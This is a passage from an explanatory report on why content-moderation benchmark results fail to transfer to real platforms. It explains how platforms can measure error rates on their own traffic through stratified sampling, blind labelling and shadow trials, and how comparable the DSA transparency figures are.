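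Prevalence could also explain the averages. General insults appear in 591 of the 2,000 texts, so many more texts violate the shopping rules than the tournament rules. If the share of violating texts fell from 40% to 21%, GPT-4.1's precision would fall from 0.72 to 0.51 even if its error rates stayed the same. The published measures for this task are precision and F1, which do not separate the two explanations. Whichever explanation is right, a platform could not use a precision figure from one setting in another.

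In the other part of GMP, models must name every violation in a text, and 81% of the violating texts break more than one rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 was 0.79 with all labels pooled but 0.54 when each of the 12 categories counted equally, because it did worse on rare categories such as drug abuse and disability. Missing a violation matters when each rule has its own review band. With the costs in the earlier examples, a possible threat needs review once its probability reaches 0.01, while a minor insult never does. If a model recognises only the insult in a post that also contains a threat, the post might never reach a reviewer. The study's models are all out of date and its merged texts are artificial, so newer models may miss fewer of these combinations in real posts.

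### Other countries, languages and targets

Even if a benchmark's policy suits a platform, the platform's users may write about different subjects, in different languages, from those in the benchmark. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared results on academic datasets with results on a representative day of Twitter. The researchers drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries from all the tweets posted on September 21, 2022. Three trained annotators labelled each tweet under detailed guidelines, and all three agreed on 93.4% of them. On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

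The researchers measured average precision, which is precision averaged over all levels of recall. Across the models, languages and countries, it was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the representative tweets. The table shows the results for Perspective in five languages.

| Language | HateCheck | Academic datasets | Representative tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.1% | 58.9% | 10.1% |
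| German | 96.0% | 53.6% | 18.8% |
| Spanish | 96.0% | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| French | 96.9% | 40.1% | 37.7% |
| Arabic | 89.6% | 18.7% | 10.2% |

Of the five languages, English had the best result on academic datasets and the worst on representative tweets. A platform that used the academic results to allocate reviewers across languages would have assigned too few to English.

Much of the overall drop occurs because hateful posts are rarer in the representative tweets. A model that scored posts at random would have an average precision equal to the share of hateful posts, which is roughly 31% in English academic datasets and 0.4% in the representative English tweets. Relative to random scoring, Perspective did better on the representative tweets than on the academic datasets. The low figures mean that reviewers would read a great many acceptable posts, but they do not prove that models rank live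 posts badly.

Prevalence cannot explain all the differences between countries. Hate was rarer in Nigerian tweets (0.3%) than in American ones (0.5%), yet the best model's average precision was 30.9% in Nigeria and 12.3% in the United States. The Nigerian model was trained with a definition of hate much like the one the annotators used. Political hate made up as much as 66% of all hate in German tweets, but academic datasets contain relatively little of it. Across the 12 samples, models did better where the targets of hate in academic datasets matched those on Twitter (correlation 0.76), while the amount of labelled data had no significant effect. There were only 12 samples, and some contained very few hateful tweets (31 in Kenya), but these results suggest that a large benchmark that covers the wrong targets is a poor guide. Models also did worse when they were moved from Wikipedia discussions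 to news comments.

Whether a flagged post is a false alarm sometimes depends on the platform's policy. On average, about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive without being hateful. A platform that bans all insults would want to catch many of these.

Tonneau and colleagues also estimated that reviewers using the best public models would need to read at least 10% of all tweets to catch over 80% of the hateful ones. For English alone, that was 5.1 million tweets a day, or 42,500 hours of reading at 30 seconds each. If reviewers could read only 1% of tweets, they would find 20% to 40% of the hateful ones in most languages. The models were especially likely to miss hateful tweets that annotators had disagreed on, so reviewers who start with the highest-scoring tweets would tend to miss borderline hate.

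These estimates apply to public models from 2024. Platforms also have private models, user reports and account histories, which could reduce how many posts human reviewers need to read. Newer general models may also do better. Gemini 3.5 caught 67% of the unsafe posts in a random sample from Bluesky while flagging about 3% of all posts. But most of Bluesky's labels concern sexual content, so that result may not apply to hate speech.

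### New words and new meanings

A benchmark preserves the language of the period its posts come from. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) describes how this leads models to miss new slurs and to flag harmless posts when a word's meaning has changed. Earlier studies cited in *HALTT* (2026) found that hate-speech classifiers did much worse on posts from outside the period of their training data.

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models in two ways, first on 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o, the best model, had an F1 of 0.76 for hateful posts from 2017 and 0.60 for those from 2022. Most of the models shared this pattern, which the researchers see as a failure to keep up with changing language.

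The published scores suggest that most of GPT-4o's decline has a simpler explanation, which is that hateful posts made up a smaller share of the sample. One small model never correctly identified a hateful post, so its F1 on non-hateful posts depends almost entirely on how common those posts were. Its scores imply that the hateful share fell from about 50% to about 30%. If GPT-4o's error rates had stayed constant, that change alone would have lowered its F1 to about 0.63. The same calculation implies that GPT-4o caught about 80% of the hateful posts in both years, while its false-alarm rate rose from 31% to 36%.

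The second test is better evidence because it changes only one word at a time. Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 341 pairs of sentences in which the second sentence replaces a word with a newly coined one that means the same, such as "doomscrolling". Both sentences should get the same label, but six of the 20 models labelled them differently in more than 10% of the pairs. GPT-4o did so in 9.4% and Perspective in 2.9%. A new insult could likewise score well below the review band, and then no reviewer would see the post.

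Adding new slang to a word filter is a crude remedy because many slang terms also have unrelated meanings. Denitto and Savoldi (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, searched Urban Dictionary entries for terms used in queer communities. Of the 3,184 sentences they found, 58% used the term in an unrelated sense, as with "bear", "tea" or "drag". The rate would differ on a social network, but a filter for these words would still send reviewers many irrelevant posts.

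### Missing threads, images and account history

Many public datasets consist of single pieces of text. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* reports that 96% of the Bluesky posts labelled rude and 79% of those labelled as threats are replies. A reviewer would often need to see the original post to judge them. Tonneau and colleagues had the same difficulty judging replies that might have been hateful, such as one about "illegal migrants" that ended "they say it themselves".

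Text-only datasets also leave out most of the content that some platforms moderate. In that study, about nine in ten labels on Bluesky posts are for pornography, other sexual content or nudity, and these categories consist mostly of images. The benchmark by Majumdar and colleagues includes images, but not threads, video or linked pages.

A platform's model may use the thread and the author's history, which can change a post's score. "See you after school" might score 0.40 alone, 0.05 in a friendly thread and 0.90 after a week of threats. A threshold fitted to scores for the text alone cannot be assumed to give the same error rates when the scores also reflect this context. The platform's error rates could be lower than the benchmark's because its model has more evidence, or higher because the model handles long threads badly.

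### Test items in the training data

If a model was trained on a benchmark's items and labels, it may do better on them than on similar new posts. It may also be more confident on them, in which case a platform that relied on the benchmark would set its review band too narrow. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) explains that people quickly copy new benchmarks into other collections and forums, from which developers gather training data. Restricting access only partly protects a benchmark, because a model can learn from another model that was trained on the items.

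The evidence on contamination from moderation datasets is limited and mixed. Di Bonaventura and colleagues found no sign that contamination explained their results on new words. Two of Hu's four guard models had trained on data that overlapped with the benchmark, but the four models' average calibration error was about 0.13 with or without the overlapping datasets.

Outsiders often cannot check whether a detector saw a benchmark's examples in training. *HateModerate* (2023), which tests hate-speech detectors against moderation policies, removed examples that one detector might have seen. It could not do the same for OpenAI's and Perspective's detectors, because their training data was not public. Dong and colleagues rewrote and merged texts partly to avoid this contamination, but accept that they cannot rule it out.

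Training on material that resembles a benchmark can inflate results in a similar way. The four successive models from the Dynabench project had improved greatly on HateCheck, a test of known weaknesses. When Di Bonaventura and colleagues ran them on their Reddit posts, the average F1 was 0.60 for the first model and 0.59 for the last, so the gains had not carried over to ordinary posts.

### What does carry over

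The types of failure found on a benchmark often occur on a platform too, even when their rates differ. HateCheck, which tests models on short sentences, found that models flag people who quote hate to condemn it. Tonneau and colleagues found the same mistake on real tweets, including one that asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". A failure on a benchmark is therefore a good reason to look for that failure on the platform. It matters there only if the platform uses the same version of the model with a similar prompt, its users write such posts, and its policy treats them in the same way.

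A model's general tendency toward false alarms or misses may not hold on a particular platform. When Hu removed each of the seven datasets in turn, the models' order from most to least prone to false alarms stayed the same. But that order is based on averages over many datasets, and a platform is more like a single new dataset. Mistral 7B, for example, had more misses than false alarms on BeaverTails (38% and 22%) but far more false alarms than misses on Aegis (65% and 4%).

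Comparing models on identical items removes some of the problems, since every model faces the same posts, labels and prevalence. The comparison is useful for a platform if:

- the items resemble its posts and the labels follow a similar policy;
- nobody chose the items because one of the models failed on them, and none of the models trained on them;
- the models have the same false-alarm rate, at a level the platform can afford;
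- the difference is larger than chance would produce.

In *Iris Content Guard*, the best model caught 78.6% of harmful requests with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If 2.7% of a platform's posts were harmful, that model would flag about 7% of all posts, and only 30% of the flagged posts would be harmful. A platform whose reviewers can read only 1% of posts needs to compare models at a much lower false-alarm rate, where they could rank differently.

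Rankings can also change with the type of content. In the same study, Shieldstral ranked second at catching harmful chatbot responses but flagged a third of random Bluesky posts. Di Bonaventura and colleagues found that model rankings on four standard hate-speech datasets agreed only modestly, with an average correlation of 0.36. Correlations between those rankings and the rankings on dated posts and new words were mostly negative, but every confidence interval included zero. With only 20 models, their study does not establish whether rankings carry over or reverse.

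Benchmarks are most dependable for rejecting a model that is plainly unfit. Llama 3.1 8B flagged at least 66% of the acceptable items in each of Hu's seven datasets. Changing the prompt helped, but the false-alarm rate never fell below 33% in the three datasets where Hu tried this. A platform can reject such a model without further testing if the items are clearly acceptable under its own policy, the prompt is reasonable, and the model fails by too wide a margin for the choice of items to explain. The model flagged 86% of the acceptable conversations based on Reddit, so trick questions were not the only cause of its false alarms. Passing the same benchmark shows only that a model is worth including in the platform's own tests.

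## How a platform can test on its own traffic

A platform can measure what public benchmarks cannot tell it by labelling a sample of its own posts. A full local test has six steps:

1. Draw a random sample of posts, including ones the system removed, to estimate prevalence and the miss rate.
2. Draw extra posts with scores near the thresholds.
3. Have trained reviewers label all these posts under the platform's policy, without seeing the model's score or decision.
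4. Weight the labels to correct for the extra sampling.
5. Run the new system on live posts without letting it act.
6. Release it in stages, and keep sampling afterwards.

The platform first has to choose between counting posts and counting views. The number of posts determines how much work reviewers get, while the number of views is closer to how much harm users experience. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily audit at Pinterest that measures violating content's share of views. The two measures can differ widely. If 2.7% of posts violate the policy and each gets a tenth as many views as an ordinary post, violating posts get only about 0.3% of views. Snap reports that about 1 in 10,000 views on Snapchat in the second half of 2025 was of violating content. This share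 of views is not comparable with the 2.7% of posts that annotators judged unsafe on Bluesky.

### How many random posts a test needs

Suppose a platform wants to know its miss rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. In the worst case, a miss rate of 50%, it needs

1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 385 violating posts.

If 2.7% of posts violate the policy, a random sample needs about 14,000 posts (385 / 0.027) to include 385 violating ones. At 30 seconds per post, one person would need about 119 hours to label them. If only 0.3% of posts violated the policy, the sample would have to be nine times as large.

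The false-alarm rate is much easier to measure because nearly all the posts in a random sample are acceptable. With the same 14,000 posts, a platform could measure a false-alarm rate of 2.5% to within about 0.3 points.

### Taking more posts where violations are likely

Stratified sampling reduces the labelling. The platform sorts posts into groups, or strata, by score, samples each group at a different rate, and then weights the results. In this invented example, a platform with a million posts a day leaves up those scoring below 0.30, escalates those from 0.30 to 0.90, and removes the rest:

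| Score | Posts | Labelled | Violating posts in sample | Weight of each labelled post | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | 900,000 | 4,000 | 12 | 225 | 2,700 |
| 0.10 to 0.30 | 60,000 | 1,200 | 96 | 50 | 4,800 |
| 0.30 to 0.90 | 30,000 | 500 | 200 | 60 | 12,000 |
| Above 0.90 | 10,000 | 200 | 150 | 50 | 7,500 |

The weight is the number of posts in the group divided by the number labelled. The estimated total is 27,000 violations, a prevalence of 2.7%. The system leaves up 7,500 of the 27,000, so its miss rate is 28%, with a margin of about 5 points. A simple random sample would need about 11,400 posts for the same margin, nearly twice the 5,900 used here.

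The platform can also use the table to set its thresholds. Posts scoring from 0.10 to 0.30 have an 8% chance of violating the policy. Under Yadav's costs, a review is worthwhile when that chance is at least 10%, so extending the review band over this whole range would cost slightly more than it saved. The upper part of the range might still be worth reviewing. The platform could check by dividing the 1,200 labelled posts into groups with narrower score ranges.

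Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested stratified sampling on Civil Comments. They built a simple keyword filter that was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments. With well-chosen strata, they could estimate how many toxic comments the filter had missed using as few as half the labels a random sample would need. They recommend strata of equal size and a small pilot sample to show where more labels would help most. A poor classifier makes the strata less useful but does not bias the estimate, because people still label the sampled posts.

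The savings were smaller on real Reddit comments, where stratified sampling needed 15% to 42% fewer labels for personal attacks in six communities. Wei and colleagues estimated that moderators had removed at most 10% of the attacks in r/politics and at most 84% in r/legaladvice. These are upper limits because the researchers could not read the removed comments and assumed that every one was an attack. A platform can avoid this problem by keeping removed posts for its own tests.

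At Pinterest, a post's chance of being sampled is roughly proportional to its views multiplied by a model's risk score. This raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. A small constant added to each score gives even posts scored as harmless some chance of selection. Favouring risky posts too strongly widens the margin of error, because the few low-scoring violations in the sample then get very large weights. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the score itself made the margin of error 46% narrower than ignoring the score. Using its fourth power made the margin 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself.

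### Blind labels and their errors

To prevent automation bias, the platform should hide the model's verdict from reviewers and mix removed posts with posts that stayed up. Reviewers also need the thread and the version of the policy that was in force when the user posted.

Labelling errors matter most among low-scoring posts. In the example above, suppose reviewers wrongly label as violations 0.3% of the acceptable posts that score below 0.10. That adds about 12 false violations, each with a weight of 225, and raises the measured miss rate from 28% to 34%. A second reviewer should check every violation found in that group.

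Dobi and colleagues give a formula for the effect on prevalence. If labellers detect a share r of violations and wrongly flag a share f of acceptable content, then

measured prevalence = r × true prevalence + f × (1 − true prevalence).

With a true prevalence of 0.1%, r of 90% and f of 0.1%, the measured prevalence is 0.19%, nearly double the true figure. A platform that knows r and f can reverse the calculation:

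true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f).

Most of Pinterest's labels come from a language model, which makes daily measurement affordable. Wei and colleagues argue that relying only on classifiers for labels biases the estimate. Pinterest partly addresses this by having people label a random part of each sample, and those labels can be used to estimate r and f. When experts examined the language model's false alarms, most were borderline rather than plainly harmless. For borderline posts, the measured rate therefore depends heavily on how precisely the policy defines a violation.

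### Why appeals and user reports are biased samples

Appeals and user reports cost the platform nothing to collect, but they cover only the posts that users choose to appeal or report. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If 40% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and 5% of the others do, there are 85 appeals, of which 40 should succeed. The success rate would then be 47%, although only 10% of the removals were wrong.

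The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally over two years. In the first half of 2025, independent settlement bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed concerning Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. People choose which decisions to contest and which disputes to take further, so neither percentage is an estimate of how often platforms are wrong.

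Changes in appeals can still be a useful warning. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* considers a sudden rise in Meta's enforcement. If more wrongful removals caused the rise, appeals should also increase, so the paper checks both their number and their success rate.

User reports have different gaps. Dobi and colleagues point out that people under-report many harms and do not report violating content they were looking for. Across Pinterest's policies, prevalence was only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports. Some people also report posts maliciously. Reports are a good source of new cases for a stress test, but a fall in reports does not show that violations have fallen.

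### ModerationBench, a test on Bluesky's traffic

Outsiders can carry out much of a local test on Bluesky because its posts and moderation labels are public. Majumdar and colleagues did so for ModerationBench, the benchmark they published in September 2026. It has four groups of 1,000 posts:

| Group | How the researchers chose the posts | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Random | At random from all posts | 2.7% |
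| Moderated | At random from posts Bluesky had labelled, balanced across nine categories | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | The unlabelled posts most similar to the moderated group | 34.6% |
| Safe | From 194 verified organisations, such as news outlets and universities | 0% |

Two of the researchers judged the text and images of every post using Bluesky's categories, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81.

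Only the random group can be used to estimate error rates for Bluesky as a whole. Based on that group, 2.7% of posts are unsafe, plus or minus 1 point. The group contains so few unsafe posts that a miss rate of 33% has a margin of error of about 18 points.

The other groups are better suited to finding problems. About one in six of Bluesky's labels in the moderated group appeared to be wrong, but the group has similar numbers of posts from all nine categories, while most of Bluesky's labels concern sexual content or nudity. Estimating an overall error rate would require a weight for each category. Weighting could not correct the near-moderated group, because the researchers took only the most similar posts. The safe group is very easy to classify. With the full policy, none of the four main models flagged any of its posts, but Gemma 4 flagged about 2.5% of the acceptable random posts.

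The researchers used these groups to compare two ways of telling a model what a platform allows. The first was written instructions of up to about 3,000 words, made up of label descriptions, the reasons behind the policy, and detailed rules. The second was a set of examples, with ten past decisions for each label plus ten safe posts. The detailed rules came from Hive, the commercial classifier Bluesky uses, because Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow.

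Typical examples of each label worked best. Choosing the past decisions most similar to the post under review worked much worse, because models then flagged too many posts, often as rude. Bluesky had labelled all of those similar posts, which may have made an acceptable post look like a violation too.

These are the results on random posts, with the full instructions or with typical examples:

| Model | Instructions: precision | Instructions: recall | Instructions: F1 | Examples: precision | Examples: recall | Examples: F1 |
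|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

Examples made little difference to Gemini. With examples, Gemma and GPT-5.6 caught more unsafe posts but also flagged more posts that were acceptable. That trade-off could suit a platform that sends flagged posts to reviewers rather than removing them, though Gemma caught only six or seven more unsafe posts. Examples also made Gemma about 6.5 times slower and roughly tripled the cost of using Gemini and GPT-5.6. Most other open models did worse with examples than with written instructions, so instructions are the better starting point.

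The researchers also asked models which rules supported their decisions on the moderated posts. Gemma never cited about half of the 177 rules. A platform could list the uncited rules to find those its test set hardly covers, though a model's citations may not reflect how it reached its decision.

### A trial run before release

In a trial run, sometimes called shadow mode, the new system scores live posts while the old one still makes the decisions. The platform records both systems' decisions and labels a sample of the posts where they differ.

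Suppose that, out of a million posts, the new system would remove 3,000 that the old one leaves up, and the old one removes 2,000 that the new one would leave up. Reviewers label 300 from each set and find that 80% of the first and 50% of the second violate the policy. Switching would catch 2,400 more violations but miss 1,000 that the old system catches, for a net gain of 1,400. It would add 600 wrongful removals and avoid 1,000, for a net reduction of 400. The platform needs only 600 labels for this comparison because posts that both systems treat alike cannot affect it.

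The platform can also use the recorded scores to calculate how many posts any pair of thresholds would send to reviewers each hour in each language. A daily average could hide an evening peak that overwhelms the Hindi queue.

A trial run cannot test how reviewers respond to the new system's cases or how users respond to its decisions. To test these, the platform has to let the system act on a small random share of accounts, perhaps 1%, and compare them with the rest. At first, the system could only escalate cases to reviewers, who can stop wrongful removals, and automatic removal could be allowed later. The platform should decide in advance what results would make it return to the old system, such as a certain rise in successful appeals or waiting times.

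The random audit has to continue after release, including among posts that score below the review band. Small audits detect only large changes. A platform that audits 500 random posts a day and compares one week with the next would reliably notice a rise in prevalence from 2.7% to about 3.8%, but not a rise to 3%. Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each of three policy areas and can detect changes of 5% to 6.5% relative to the usual level.

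An apparent rise in prevalence may also come from the labels. When Pinterest's system raises an alert, staff relabel the same items and send the ones that most affect the estimate to experts before accepting the change as real. When Pinterest updates the risk model used for sampling, it calculates prevalence with both the old and new scores. The two estimates should agree, since the weights correct for the choice of sample.

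### What European law requires platforms to publish

Few platforms are as open as Bluesky, so outsiders mostly depend on what companies must disclose by law. Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires reports on automated moderation to include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Small companies are exempt unless they run a very large platform (one with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU). Very large platforms must report every six months and break the indicators down by official EU language.

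*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) added a common template. Companies have to report accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content", describe how they calculated them, and give a measure of users' exposure to violating content. But the template does not specify how to choose the test posts or decide the correct answers. It also requires only a qualitative description of a system's parameters, so a platform can comply without publishing its thresholds.

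Article 20 covers complaints about moderation decisions, including a platform's refusal to act on a report. In Prighter's copy of the text, platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not "solely on the basis of automated means". Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that this wording may allow staff to supervise the system without examining each complaint. The template includes the number of complaints, their outcomes and the median time to a decision, but not the number that a person examined. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from these figures whether a platform's staff examine each complaint or only supervise the system.

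### Why the reported error rates are hard to compare

The first reports under the common template cover July to December 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected them from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. The last column in this table is not in the reports. It is the share of violating items in the test set that the other three numbers imply, if all three come from the same items:

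violating share = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2 × recall + recall / precision).

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied violating share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | At most 1% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | About 1% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | About 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | About 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Impossible (over 100%) |

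Facebook appears to miss nearly half of violating content and TikTok only 6%, but they seem to have used very different test sets. Facebook's numbers fit a sample of ordinary traffic, and TikTok's fit a set made up almost entirely of violations. If TikTok or its users had already found most of those violations, the test would leave out the ones nobody had caught. Gemma's miss rate on Bluesky was far lower for posts the platform had already labelled than for random ones. So Facebook's higher miss rate could come from a harder test rather than a worse system.

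Snapchat's three numbers cannot all describe the same items, so they probably come from different samples or from averages. YouTube's recall figure would mean that its automated systems catch 15 in every 10,000 violating items. YouTube also reported about 30 million actions on its own initiative. If most of those were automated, that recall would imply well over ten billion violating items in six months, so the figure more likely reflects an error or an unusual definition.

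Comparisons over time are also difficult. TikTok (2025) reported an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for its moderation in the first half of 2025. For the second half, Social Media Today quotes 97.6% precision for TikTok's automated decisions, while the accuracy in the common template is 91.8%. The drop from 99.2% to 91.8% may reflect a different measure rather than worse moderation.

Trujillo and colleagues also compared the reports with a public EU database in which platforms must record individual decisions. Excluding ads, YouTube had recorded about 170,000 of its 30 million actions in the database. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. Only these two platforms gave error rates for all 24 official EU languages, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave them by country. Some numbers may also change after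 publication. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) replaced the first version after about a month.

The European Commission says the common format makes it easy to compare how many moderation decisions platforms make in areas such as scams or the protection of minors. Even those counts need to be checked against the database, and a shared format does little to make error rates comparable until platforms also use the same sampling method.

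### How much platforms should disclose

The main argument for wider disclosure is that moderation errors harm users, but only the platform can measure those errors. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) begins its call for accountability with an error statistic for Meta's terrorism detectors that the public learned from leaked documents. Zornetta (2026) notes that critics have long seen transparency reports as public relations, and regards the DSA's independent audits as an important way to make the reports verifiable.

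Platforms have reasons to keep some details secret, since people who know exactly where a threshold is may write posts that stay just below it. Notes of a meeting with Snap, published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), describe a tool meant for users who did not realise that their content might be harmful, not to show bad actors how far they can go. Secrecy matters most when a platform uses a commercial classifier that anyone can pay to use, because an abuser could score drafts until one passed. An abuser without access to the scores gains little from knowing that the threshold is 0.90, but could still learn by posting and seeing what the platform removes.

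The risk of evasion is a weaker reason to withhold error rates. Wei and colleagues argue that precision and recall show the effects of a threshold, and that a platform can publish them without the threshold itself. Pinterest also cites regulatory and legal obligations for keeping its absolute prevalence confidential for sensitive policies, though it has published its sampling method in detail. A platform may also fear that an honest test will make it look worse than competitors that use easier tests, as Facebook's recall might. Requiring every platform to use the same sampling method would remove much of that disadvantage. Platforms could then publish error rates for each language, with sample sizes and margins of error, and show their thresholds and individual test posts only to auditors bound by confidentiality.
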